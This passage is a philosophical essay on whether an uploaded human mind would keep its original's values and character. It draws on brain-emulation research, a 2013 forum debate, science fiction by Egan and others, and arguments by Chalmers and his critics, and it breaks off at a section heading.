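# Whether an uploaded mind would keep its moral values and character

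## What an upload is, and what keeping one's values would mean

An upload is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Researchers also call it a whole brain emulation. Nobody has made one of a human being. Much of the philosophical writing about uploads is about whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original, the biological human it copies. Whether it would still care about the same things is a narrower question. Suppose a technician copies the brain of a kind and honest woman. Would the copy be kind, tell the truth and keep the promises she made? Some people think a faithful copy would keep a person's values because it would keep the processes that produce them. Others think moral character depends on a living body, and still others think values would survive the transfer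 but change afterwards.

All of these positions appeared in a discussion on an internet forum in 2013. One participant expected to want roughly the same things after becoming a high-fidelity upload, and thought that someone altruistic towards humanity would stay altruistic. Another doubted this, because altruism may depend on the brain's machinery for empathy, which may stop working in a mind that can no longer relate to humans. The reply was that an altruistic upload would still be altruistic in its first minute awake, and that its surroundings would change it later only if the same experiences would have changed the original too. The doubter agreed about the first minute but thought the upload's values might have drifted by the 999,999th, which at ordinary speed would come a little under two years later. The doubter guessed that a sensible upload would work on protecting its values first,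 but it would be working on a brain that had evolved without a plan, and it might run out of time.

These two claims are compatible, because one is about copying and the other is about living afterwards. The condition in the reply also matters more than it seems to. No human has ever woken up as software, so nobody knows how the original would have reacted to it.

Another participant objected that a copy of the mind without the body would lose hunger, thirst and tiredness, and so would be a new kind of agent that wants different things. Others answered that immediate physical needs take up perhaps a couple of hours of conscious effort a day and hardly shape a person's long-term goals, and that people whose illness prevents them from eating normally are no less human. If hunger turns out to matter, they added, the builders should simulate it. The objector then argued that software is by definition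 not a human, just as a simulated piece of wood is not wood, but conceded that an exact simulation with all the typical human limitations would probably have human wants. I think that concession matters more than the definition, because the remaining dispute is over how much of the body the software has to include.

### How an upload would be made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. While the subject is alive, researchers record how the neurons fire, both to learn how the cells behave and to have data to check the model against. After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome,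 a wiring diagram that shows single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them until the model's neurons fire as those in the living brain did. Finally they run the model in a simulated or robotic body, which supplies it with sights and sounds and carries out its movements.

The builders of an upload would model each small part of the brain without looking for the person's values. They assume that if each model responds as the original part did, the whole will respond as the person did, with the same honesty as well as the same handwriting. They would need to know a great deal about neurons but almost nothing about conscience. This makes the method attractive, but it also means they could get the conscience wrong and not know where to look for the error.

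Electron microscopy shows the shape of the brain's wiring but very little of its chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse uses or which receptors the receiving neuron has. This chemistry helps determine how strongly one neuron drives another, so a copy could in principle have every connection in place and still differ from the original in temper. The modellers must also decide whether synapses change with use, as real ones do. An upload with fixed synapses might be safe from some kinds of drift, but it would struggle to get to know new people. If its synapses can change, the upload can learn, but its values can also change as it does.

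Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The same goes for a promise that the diarist made and never wrote down. An emulation can still be a poor one, because fidelity, or how closely a copy reproduces the original's processes and behaviour, is measured separately and comes in degrees.

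Slicing and scanning is the destructive form of uploading, in which the original is dead before the upload starts. In the gradual form, surgeons work on a conscious patient. They simulate a small clump of neurons, let the patient confirm that the simulation works, remove the clump, and repeat the process with the neighbouring clump until no brain remains. A non-destructive upload would need a scanner that reads the whole brain and leaves it intact, so that both the original and the copy survive. No such scanner exists, and methods that work from outside the skull, such as functional MRI and EEG, cannot pick out single neurons.

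The form of uploading affects what anyone could learn about the copy's values. A non-destructive upload and its original could be given the same moral dilemma on the same day and their responses compared. In gradual uploading, the patient judges each replacement herself, so a faulty replacement that dulled her conscience might also dull her ability to notice the change.

### Where brain emulation stands

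Human uploading is a long way off, mainly for lack of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving individual cells and spikes. The shorter web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 95 per cent and names the nearest cases: larval zebrafish, with about 80 per cent of the brain covered, and the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about half of its 300 or so neurons. A human has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Recordings of activity and a wiring diagram from the same individual are exceptionally rare even in small animals. For questions about character this may be the worst gap, since a brain model pieced together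 from several people would not have any particular person's conscience. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle where one of the report's authors works, described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and estimated three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly. The report deliberately excludes the preservation of personality from its scope.

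In March 2026 a company, Eon Systems, demonstrated a simulated fruit fly, and neuroscientists rejected the word "upload" for it. (Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, another of the report's authors, holds equity in the company.) There are good reasons to reject the word. Models of the whole fly brain have predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that shifts how whole circuits behave, and where recordings are missing, modellers have to infer what neurons do from their wiring, which leaves many of a model's settings undetermined. A simulated fly may therefore groom convincingly through mechanisms that no real fly uses. An upload also has to be a copy of one individual, including whatever that individual had learned, and fly-like behaviour does not establish that.

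### What there is to keep

A value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and is disposed to protect or pursue. A man who sends money to flood victims he will never meet, and would send it even if nobody ever found out, values their welfare. It can be hard to tell a value from a means to something else. One participant in the 2013 discussion recalled treasuring a set of coloured alphabet blocks as a small child, but ignoring them as an adult who could picture every interesting arrangement without them. The blocks had been a means all along, and caring about other people might turn out to be the same. Another participant was sure that it would not, arguing that most people are not interesting enough to explain why anyone cares about them. That is a fair point, but it rests on introspection, and the child would presumably have been just as sure about the blocks. An upload that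 no longer needed other people for anything would be a harder test of whether it cared about them for their own sake.

Character consists of lasting dispositions to feel, judge and act in certain ways. An honest shopper, for example, hands back extra change even when she is tired or the cashier would not have noticed. A moral commitment is a binding tie to a person, promise or principle that the agent treats as settled. A daughter who has promised to visit her father every Sunday, for instance, does not reconsider the promise each week.

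A copy could keep some of these and lose others. An upload might value honesty as much as the original did, and sincerely say so, but lie more often because she no longer feels the shame that used to stop her. She would have kept her value but not her character. Commitments raise a different problem because they attach to particular people. If the scan leaves the original alive, two agents remember making the promise to the father, although it was a promise that one person would visit. Philosophers call a value indexical when it refers to the holder, as when a parent wants to raise his own child himself. A perfect copy of such a value may refer to a different person.

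Judging whether an upload has kept its values also requires a baseline. People change a good deal between 18 and 80, so an upload compared in its tenth year with the original on the day of the scan would fail just for changing as people normally do. It is fairer to compare the upload with what the original would have become after the same experiences, which is roughly the comparison assumed in the first-minute argument. People fear value drift, meaning change that the agent did not choose and might not have endorsed beforehand. Ordinary lives contain plenty of that too, so the question is whether uploading would add to it. Comparing the upload with the original is hard, because a destructive scan leaves no original to follow, and an original who survives goes on to live a different life.

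### New substrate, greater ability, new circumstances

Writers who tell stories or make arguments about uploading tend to change several things at once and attribute the result to the upload. The substrate is the physical material a mind runs on. Changing only the substrate would mean moving from neurons to chips while keeping the same speed, memory and family, with a convincing simulated body. Augmentation makes a mind faster, cleverer or otherwise more capable. An upload's circumstances might also differ, since it might never age, might meet copies of itself, and might have old friends who don't accept it as the person they knew.

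People's expectations differ sharply across these cases. One of the 2013 participants saw no reason why a change of substrate would alter a wish that others not suffer, but expected to have radically different values within hours of anything that doubled their intelligence. An opponent asked why the distinction mattered, since most uploads would be augmented in practice. That forecast may well be right, but it is a poor reason to attribute changed values to the hardware, since a biological human with an equally powerful implant would face the same risk and an unaugmented upload would not. Prison or sudden wealth can likewise change a person without any intervention in their brain.

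Some cases are hard to classify. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would reach its 999,999th minute in under 17 hours of ordinary time. Speed counts as augmentation, but much of its effect might come through the upload's circumstances, because its family would seem almost motionless to it. An upload might also lack normal hunger for two different reasons. The builders might leave out hormones that the original's brain responded to, which would make the copy less faithful. Or they might include the hormones but keep the simulated stomach permanently full, which would give a faithful copy an unusual life. People who argue about the missing body often don't say which of these they mean.

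Even the gradual procedure, which looks like the cleanest change of substrate, changes more than the substrate. In one well-known version, the surgeons occasionally merge several simulated clumps into a single, more efficient program, which is safe only if the merged program is equivalent to the clumps it replaces. At the end, they install the result in a new body that the patient has chosen. If she came out colder towards her friends, it would be hard to tell which step had caused the change.

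### "It has my character" and "it is me"

The objector in the 2013 discussion imagined someone making a simulated version of every human and then killing all the people. The objector felt that this would destroy humanity, even though code with the same desires still existed somewhere. Another participant replied that flesh and blood would be gone, but at least some of people's values, opinions and dreams would persist in any working backup. A third said that backing people up does not make killing them any less murderous.

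One can accept all three remarks, because whether a copy has my character and whether the copy is me are separate questions. After a non-destructive upload, the original could agree that the copy is exactly as honest and loving as she is, and still object strongly to being killed. Two people can have the same character, but most of us think that only one person can be her. Someone can also remain the same person while their character changes. A man may return from a war harder and more suspicious than he left, and his wife will usually say that he has changed, which assumes that he is still the man she married.

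Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate question. Someone who thinks it would feel nothing can still expect its behaviour to show whether it tells the truth and looks after the original person's children. It is harder to say whether a mind that felt nothing could care about the children for their own sake. Anyone who thinks it couldn't will conclude that an upload that did these things had kept the person's conduct but lost their values.

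## What stories about uploaded minds show happening to a person's conscience

No human has been uploaded, so people who want to picture an upload usually turn to fiction. Novelists and screenwriters have imagined in some detail how an uploaded person might feel about an old crime, a lover or a rival. They disagree about whether the copy's conscience would stay as strong as the original's. When a copy does become morally worse, writers blame different causes, such as tampering with the mind, sudden power, or the people who own the computer. The cause matters more than the ending, because a copy that someone has edited is a different case from one that started out faithful and then became worse.

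### Guilt that survives copying

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) calls uploaded minds Copies. A clinic scans a person's brain, and the resulting program lives in a simulated body and surroundings. Thomas Riemann, heir to a merchant bank, is one of the richest Copies. SuperSummary's plot summary, *Permutation City*, distinguishes three Riemanns. The biological man killed a young woman, Anna, during a violent argument in Hamburg in 1985, and nobody caught him. His Copy lives in a virtual Frankfurt and still feels guilty about the killing. The Copy makes a clone from a deathbed scan and stages a scene in which the dying clone wakes briefly and believes it is the biological Riemann. After watching the recording, the Copy decides that nobody can absolve him by dying in his place. He gives the frozen clone to Paul Durham, who is building a computer world meant to last forever.

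In that world the clone lives alone in a sealed environment, which he takes for Hell, and relives the killing again and again. He carves a running count into his abdomen with a vegetable knife, because he doesn't trust the clocks and his skin keeps healing. In the scene Egan shows, the count reaches 1,053,902. The critic Ross Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, takes this as the number of times the clone has relived the crime, although the clone no longer knows what it measures. He has read every book in his library at least a dozen times and gone through a hundred religious conversions.

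He also knows that he should have called an ambulance, and that it would have taken very little courage or love. He has even worked out that his visions of his own mutilation help him avoid the subject, since pain stops him thinking. Yet when he kneels over Anna, he kills her again. He can still judge the act, but his judgement doesn't change what he does. According to EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, another summary, he ends up in an alternate universe where he saved her.

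In Egan's explanation, the copied Riemann feels guilty because he remembers killing someone, and the memory feels the same to him as it would to the man who did it. Farnell points out that nothing can persuade the Copy to see himself as a dead man's innocent software child, even though the killing happened in 1985 and the software first ran in the middle of the 21st century. Despite his torment about Anna, the Copy is willing to create a second man, deceive him about what he is and pass him on to Durham. An essay in Reactor, a science-fiction magazine, describes him as a guilty banker who sends his cloned self to hell. The original had also harmed someone else to protect himself, so his character arguably survived the copying along with his guilt.

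The scan in Egan's novel captures even the caffeine receptors on each neuron, the sort of chemistry that real electron microscopes mostly miss. A copy made from such a detailed scan would almost certainly feel guilty, because it has whatever made the original feel guilty. With a poorer scan, Egan could just as easily have written about a banker who remembers the killing but feels no guilt.

Maria Deluca also keeps her conscience, though in a gentler way. She is a programmer who helps Durham design the seed of an artificial living world without believing it will ever run. Her Copy wakes seven thousand years later and finds the world inhabited by intelligent, insect-like creatures. She is furious with Durham for waking her, and she grieves for an Earth she can't reach. But she decides she can't abandon the creatures, because she helped create them. She also puts off tampering with her own brain,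 which other Copies do freely.

### Minds that someone can edit

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, David Hawthorne dies in a rock-climbing accident four years after his scan. His Copy wakes in the virtual slums, where poor Copies run slowly on cheap computing time, and eventually takes the name Peer. His lover Kate introduces him to Solipsist Nation, a philosophy whose followers make their own worlds and believe they owe nothing to the outside one. Peer runs a program called an exoself, which can adjust any part of the model of his brain. Before climbing down a skyscraper of infinite height, he uses it to remove his desire for food, sleep and company. He also adds false memories so that he seems to have been climbing for ever, although he has been climbing for only seven minutes when Kate interrupts him.

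At this stage Peer has added memories to himself but has never erased any, so whatever he turns into, one person is still left at the end to take responsibility for it. He considers this unity the last of his human delusions, and the thought of giving it up makes him dizzy with fear. Thousands of years later he is making table legs. He has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas, spent 67 years studying the human brain and proved new theorems in group theory. He chose to have his exoself impose a new passion on him at random every few decades, but he did not choose the passions themselves.

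It is hard to say whether this counts as value drift. Peer endorsed the process, but David Hawthorne never endorsed the passion for table legs it produced. Peer can hardly object now, because the exoself makes each new pursuit satisfying. When Kate complains, he asks whether she would prefer something socially useful, such as famine relief or counselling the dying. He is teasing her, but on his scheme famine relief would be one more pastime. A man who took it up because it was chosen at random might do a great deal of good for fifty years, then drop it for comic opera without regret. Someone who cared about the starving for their own sake would surely try to prevent that change.

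Peer does protect one attachment, his interest in Kate, but he has not kept the habit of paying attention to her. He has set that interest as one of the few things about himself that may not change, yet he has not met her for almost ten years. When she calls, he leaves his lathe, feeling that love requires sacrifices, and soon misses the smell of wood dust.

Egan does not blame the copying for any of this. Kate has similar tools, and she converted Peer to the philosophy, but she lets herself be bored and unhappy, and she envies her neighbours. Peer tells her that her dissatisfaction is as deliberate as his contentment. He has a point, since a person who knows she could switch off her discontent has in some sense decided to keep it. Farnell judges Peer more harshly. He sees Peer's withdrawal as an escapist abandonment of moral concerns, which he finds in cyberspace fiction generally.

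Durham also edits himself near the end of the novel. Exhausted after 25 lives, he refuses to move to a new world when the old one collapses. Maria persuades him to reshape himself instead, and after he makes a few changes to his mental state, he agrees to go. It is unclear how much his agreement means, since he first removed the state of mind that had made him refuse. Maria wonders where the line falls between a change like that and death.

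In Egan's short story *Uncanny Valley* (2017), the editing happens before the copy wakes. A dying television writer named Adam Morris pays a company for a side-load, a model of a person built from partial data without a full brain scan. Technicians transfer what they can of Morris into a ready-made template over many sessions. The copy, also called Adam, gets a young artificial body and the use of the inheritance. When a hostile relative calls him "Mr. Sixty Percent", he protests that the likeness is at least seventy percent by some metrics. Egan had already used side-loading in his novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying father wants a side-load of himself to help raise his son.

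While going through the old man's bills, Adam finds a charge for "targeted occlusions", the deliberate withholding of chosen memories or traits, and sets out to discover what is missing. Decades earlier, a writer called Nathan Colman had sold a story with the same premise as one of the old man's novels. This ended the old man's hopes of a television deal, which might have brought in enough money to save his partner Carlos's sister, Adelina, from dying of cancer. Someone later broke into Colman's house and beat him to death. Adam suspects the old man, but the memory fragments he recovers suggest that Carlos did it and the old man kept the secret, although Egan never states this outright.

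The old man wanted to spare his successor the memory of the killing, but he could not cut out that memory alone, because innocent memories would have led back to it. Adam compares him to a cancer surgeon taking the widest possible margin. The deleted memories included the years when the old man worked two jobs and gave every spare dollar to Adelina. Adam therefore remembers her only as difficult, and when he learns how ill she was, he wonders whether he abandoned her and Carlos. The edit removed the evidence of the old man's best conduct along with the memory of the killing.

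The side-load may also have gained a trait that the old man lacked. Carlos once told the old man that he was too good to notice when people were trying to cheat him. Adam is suspicious of everybody, and wonders whether cynicism was a default setting in the template. This is only a passing thought in the story, but it would be a serious worry for anyone building a copy this way. The template has to fill any gaps in the data about a person, so the copy could end up with traits that the person never had.

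Adam has some kind of conscience. Before he learns the truth, he is horrified by the murder and feels for Colman's family, though he doubts that they would be better off knowing. After recovering the fragments, he finds himself defending the cover-up, arguing that handing Carlos over to face execution would have been unthinkable. He can't tell whether he is a sympathetic onlooker or the old man repeating a well-practised excuse. He then lets the family have the house, gives most of the money to a hospital in San Salvador and leaves. Adam remembers once joking with Carlos about opening a free clinic in that city, so the gift could reflect a value he got from the old man. He could also have made it because he hasn't spent thirty years living with the secret.

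### Copies with new powers

Screenwriters have mostly been interested in what an upload would do with its new abilities. In "The Schizoid Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the dying scientist Ira Graves transfers his mind into Data, an android officer on the starship *Enterprise*. His new body doesn't age and is far stronger than any human's. He is jealous over his young assistant, Kareen, and insolent to the captain, and he injures several people. He offers Kareen an android body so they can be together forever. She doesn't want it, and he crushes her hand in his excitement. In the end he gives up Data's body and leaves his knowledge in the ship's computer, but his personality is lost.

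Graves was vain and possessive before the transfer, and he committed the worst wrong in the episode while still biological, when he took over Data's body without asking. His new strength and his escape from death changed how much damage he could do and may have made him bolder, but the episode gives little reason to think that they changed what he cared about.

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), people close to an uploaded man doubt that the upload is really him. Anti-technology extremists shoot the AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet, and in his last weeks his wife, Evelyn, and their friend Max record his brain and upload him. The upload asks almost at once for a connection to the internet. Within a couple of years it has made a fortune, built an underground laboratory in the desert and developed microscopic machines that heal the sick but also let Caster act through their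 bodies. Max doubts from the start that the program is Will, and Evelyn eventually turns against it too. At the end she concludes that he was himself all along and was trying to heal the planet because she wanted it healed.

For most of the film, the people who knew Caster best can't tell whether he has kept his values. Everything he does would make sense for a loving husband with enormous power, but also for a stranger posing as him to gain more. The ending settles who he was but doesn't make his conduct acceptable. Taking control of other people's bodies would be wrong even with the best motives, and the original Caster never had the chance to do it, so nobody can say whether he would have refused.

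*Pantheon* (2022–23), an animated series based on stories by Ken Liu, has several uploads who can be compared. David Kim, a software engineer with a terminal illness, agrees to a destructive scan. The company that uploads him exploits him as a worker, but when he gets in touch with his teenage daughter, he is recognisably the father she lost. Vinod Chanda, another engineer, is abducted and uploaded against his will on his employer's orders, and he turns violently against the people responsible. Both men gain the same sort of powers. *Pantheon* attributes the difference between them to what other people did to them, and a biological man whose employer had abducted him might also want revenge. Uploads in the series can also change for a physical reason, because a flaw makes them deteriorate as they run, and faster when they strain to use their powers.

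### Copies under someone else's control

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the pseudonymous writer qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a scan of Miguel Acevedo Álvarez's brain and the first human brain scan that could be run. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes the scan's course from popularity in the 2030s to overuse and obsolescence. *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023), a blog post, says the scan leads to a "workloading" industry, which runs virtual humans on virtual machines. The post compares the scan to the FlyWire project's work on the fruit fly, but this overstates what FlyWire did, since it mapped the fly's wiring and did not produce a running fly.

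Acevedo's scan succeeds, and his upload wakes cheerful and willing to help, while most later uploads wake terrified. Its operators discover by trial and error that it works best if they tell it the year is 2033, because it then believes it is taking part in the early days of the research. If they give it a much later date, it asks what has happened to the world. When a copy becomes tired or uncooperative, they can start a fresh one from the same file. The biological Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but by then he has no control over them.

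Acevedo meets his fate because he is good-natured. A resentful man would have made a poor workload, and people would have stopped running him. Choosing among copies in this way could change what uploads in general are like without changing any individual. The operators only have to lie to Acevedo about the date, not corrupt him, and the encyclopedia describes the lie as evenly as it would a software setting. Mercator gives dehumanisation and automation as qntm's original themes, and compares the use of the scan as a tool with the use of language models and image generators. The comparison fits the operators' attitude better than it fits Acevedo, who in the story is a copy of a particular man, with his own memories and hopes.

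In the opening of *Permutation City*, the original, Durham, controls the Copies he has made of himself for his research. Each of the first four shut itself down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. Durham reran them hundreds of times with small changes to their surroundings, looking for a distraction that would make them want to stay. The fifth Copy wakes with all of Durham's memories but without his resolve. He also tries to shut down, but the release lever comes off in his hand. Durham has disabled it and left a note saying he hopes the Copy will accept the situation with dignity.

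The Copy's first reaction is that he could never have been so callous, because he is no torturer and would not have done it to anyone else. Then he sees how he could have done it to a Copy, by thinking of it as a strict form of self-control, and he is ashamed. Durham's rule against cruelty survived the copying, but it didn't protect the Copy because the original did not count him as another person. Durham's resolve failed for a related reason. While preparing for the scan, he had taken secret comfort in the thought that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear, and his willingness depended partly on being that version.

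According to SuperSummary, Egan later reveals that the Paul who goes through the experiments is the biological Durham. His partner Elizabeth has placed him in the simulation and suppressed his memories since the scan. If so, the man who woke up and lost his nerve had a biological brain throughout and only believed he was the copy.

### Stories as evidence

Egan invented statistics for how people react to waking as Copies. About 15 per cent of the mostly old and dying people who take this last resort decide within hours that they can't live that way. Among the young and healthy, who know that they have a living body outside, all have shut themselves down. A reader could easily remember these figures years later as real findings.

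In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the films recorded real events. Storytellers choose events that suit the story and don't have to estimate how likely they are, so ten novels about guilty uploads would be no better evidence than one. Yudkowsky argues that admitting a film is fiction doesn't solve the problem, because people still use it as their starting point and adjust from there. Someone who has just watched *Transcendence*, for example, will probably begin by asking whether an upload would seize control of the internet, and may never consider other questions, such as whether it would be bored.

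The sample is also biased, because plots need something to go wrong. A film about an upload who goes back to work and keeps her promises for forty years would be dull. Nick Bostrom warned in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* of a more general "good-story bias", which makes dramatic scenarios of the future seem more probable than they are. The shortage of contented uploads in fiction is therefore to be expected, whether or not real ones would be content.

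Stories are also biased in the other direction, towards copies that stay recognisable. Riemann's punishment would be pointless if the clone weren't the same sort of man as the killer. In *Transcendence*, Johnny Depp plays Caster both before and after the upload, so the audience gets the same face and voice whatever the script implies about the mind. A real emulation could fail in ways too undramatic for a film, such as being slightly less patient than the original for no discoverable reason.

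People who take fiction seriously as philosophy can accept all of this. The philosopher Noël Carroll argued in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002) that literary works can function as thought experiments, which nobody expects to supply new data. They help readers sharpen concepts they already have, often by comparing characters who have a virtue to different degrees. *Permutation City* works rather well as a thought experiment of this kind. Riemann, Peer, Kate and Maria are all Copies, but they differ in what they do with the power to change themselves. Comparing Peer with Maria makes it easier to see that much of what looks like an effect of uploading is an effect of editing. *Transcendence* is a worse thought experiment because Caster gets a new substrate, a vastly greater intellect and control of other people's bodies at roughly the same time.

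A story can also reveal an unnoticed assumption. Durham assumed that a decision he made before the scan would bind whoever woke up after it. The objection to this holds even if nobody ever builds a Copy, because a volunteer who expects to stay safe while someone else takes the risk has not shown that he would take it himself. Similarly, the old man in *Uncanny Valley* assumed that he could remove a guilty secret and leave the rest of his character intact. We can doubt this without building a side-load, since people's worst memories are often closely connected to things they did for love.

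Philosophers' thought experiments normally describe a case and let readers decide whether the person in it is to blame. Novelists do this too, but they also decide how their characters react, and those reactions are what bear on whether conscience would survive uploading. Readers can reasonably use Riemann's clone to work out whether a copy deserves blame for what its original did, but not whether a copy would feel guilty, because Egan chose how the clone would feel.

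## The view that a faithful copy keeps the person's values

Outside fiction, anyone who expects an upload to keep its original's conscience needs a reason. The usual one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's values and character are dispositions, meaning tendencies to notice, judge, react and act in particular ways when particular things happen.
2. The way the parts of a brain affect one another fixes which dispositions the person has.
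3. In a faithful copy, the parts affect one another in the same way.
4. So a faithful copy has the same dispositions when it starts, and with them the same values and character.

The conclusion applies only to the start of the copy's existence, like the first-minute claim in the 2013 forum discussion. It covers vices as well as virtues, so a faithful copy of a cruel man would be cruel.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the general form of this argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and published in 2011. He calls a property an organizational invariant if a system keeps it through any change that preserves the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Most properties are not organizational invariants. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, at some point it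 would stop digesting food. Chalmers thinks that beliefs are organizational invariants, because a state is a belief in virtue of how it affects other states and how they affect it. He does not single out values, but honesty seems to be an organizational invariant too. When a cashier hands an honest shopper too much change, she notices, feels uneasy about keeping it and gives it back. Any system whose states caused one another in the same pattern would also be honest.

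This partly answers the participant in that discussion who said that software is no more a human than simulated wood is wood. Chalmers considers a similar objection about hurricanes. A computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane, because wind and air are part of what a hurricane is, but he sees no material that is part of thinking in the same way. People who believe that moral character depends on a living body think there is such a material.

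A person's dispositions also include what they would have done in situations that never came up, so a faithful copy must match those responses too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical object runs every simple program, because the states it passes through can always be paired with the program's steps. If such a pairing were enough, even a brick wall could share someone's conscience. Chalmers replies that the pairing has to hold for all the states the system might have been in, not just those that occurred. For the same reason, a perfect recording of a week in which a woman returned all her extra change would not be honest, because it could not have responded if the cashier had made a different mistake.

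### Dispositions and experience

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. The argument requires this to be true of dispositions such as honesty and loyalty, but it does not have to be true of conscious experience. Chalmers himself thinks that a belief's causal role more or less defines it, but that no description of what pain does captures how it feels. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still think that an upload feels nothing.

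This won't satisfy people who think that a mind without feelings can't care about anyone for their own sake. To persuade them, a defender of uploading has to show that the uploaded mind would have feelings too. The best-known attempt is a thought experiment about replacing a brain one neuron at a time.

### Replacing neurons one by one

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines the gradual procedure applied to his own brain, one neuron at a time. A silicon chip replaces the first neuron, receiving the same electrical and chemical signals and producing the same outputs. Once a second chip replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The process continues until the whole brain is silicon. If the glial cells around the neurons also contribute to the brain's function, chips replace them too. Because each chip does what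 its neuron did, his dispositions to behave stay the same throughout. At a basketball game, for example, he would shout at the same moments and complain of the same headache.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the all-silicon man feels nothing. His experience must then have disappeared somewhere along the way, and Chalmers considers two ways this could have happened:

- It might have vanished all at once. In that case one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.
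- It might have faded. Halfway through the process there would then be a man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms while actually experiencing a tepid pink. Joe is awake and rational, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

Chalmers admits that neither possibility involves a contradiction, but he finds both very implausible. He concludes that experience most likely continues throughout the process. He uses a second thought experiment to argue that it would also keep the same quality. In it, a switch moves the man back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon back-up. If silicon produced different experiences, the man's experience might change from red to blue or back with each flick of the switch, and he would never notice.

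The thought experiment assumes that an upload would keep its character, so it is not evidence for that claim. Chalmers stipulates that each chip does its neuron's job, from which it follows that behaviour stays the same. His reasoning about sudden and gradual loss concerns only consciousness. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says that the possibility of such functional duplicates is a substantive claim, which he assumes in order to ask whether they would be conscious. If a real patient came out of the surgery colder towards her friends, Chalmers could correctly say that some of her chips had not been doing their job, but her character would still have changed.

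The part about consciousness matters to people who think caring is partly a feeling. If Joe were at a friend's funeral instead of a basketball game, he would weep, speak movingly about the friend and look after the widow for months, while feeling only very faint sadness and sincerely believing that he was heartbroken. If that is as hard to believe as Chalmers thinks, a copy that does everything a grieving person does is probably grieving.

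In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen answers Chalmers by assuming that the neural activity behind consciousness is holistic, so we can't treat it as a sum of separate contributions from single neurons. He says the greatest weakness of his reply is that it needs this assumption. If he is right, an upload might have no feelings behind its kindness, but it would still be disposed to act kindly.

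In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) sides with Chalmers and says he believes that both slow and fast uploading would preserve a person's consciousness and identity. Chalmers is less confident. He leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive upload but says he would hesitate before undergoing one. Hutter offers his belief as a personal remark and relies on Chalmers for the reasoning, so he adds no new argument. He doesn't mention values there, but elsewhere in the paper he predicts that once virtual lives are easy to copy, people will value life less and replace some of their present goals with others. The two positions are compatible if an upload keeps its values on waking and then lives in a society that gradually changes them.

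### What "faithful" has to mean

The argument depends on what "faithful" means, and there are two ways to define it. Chalmers asks for a copy of the brain's organization in enough detail to determine how the person is disposed to behave. A copy that meets this definition automatically has the original's dispositions. This makes the argument secure, but it doesn't help the people building the copy, who would have to know that the dispositions matched before they could call the copy faithful.

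Under the other definition, a copy is faithful if every modelled part responds as the real part did. Builders can check that, at least where they have recordings of the living brain to compare, but they have to assume that they have modelled everything that matters. Chalmers guesses that modelling the brain at the level of neurons is enough and that a coarser level might do. His guess is more plausible if the model includes the chemistry that electron microscopes mostly miss. A few drinks, for example, can make a tactful man blunt by changing how strongly his brain cells act on one another, even though they leave the wiring almost exactly as it was.

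This example suggests that systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. If a model made a random half of its synapses slightly too strong and the other half slightly too weak, many of the errors might cancel out. If it made every calming signal two per cent too weak, the errors would all push in the same direction, though no single synapse would look alarming.

Chalmers adds that two systems share an organization only if they are also in corresponding states at the same time. Otherwise his sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of him while he is awake. A scan of a preserved brain can't capture the brain's electrical activity before death. This probably matters little for values, because people wake from a general anaesthetic with their loyalties intact, which suggests that loyalties are stored in something more lasting than momentary activity. But a half-finished thought would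 be lost, as would any resolution the person had made a minute earlier and not yet committed to memory.

It may also be impossible to build a faithful copy out of silicon. Chalmers's principle is that any system with the same organization has the same experiences. Mogensen points out that this could be true even if the laws of nature allow only certain materials to have the required organization, in which case the principle would not apply to any computer. Chalmers is optimistic because the low-level laws of physics appear to be computable, and if they are, a computer could in principle simulate the processes in a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that effects of quantum gravity in the brain are not computable, but Chalmers knows of no evidence for this.

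### When two runs of one person part

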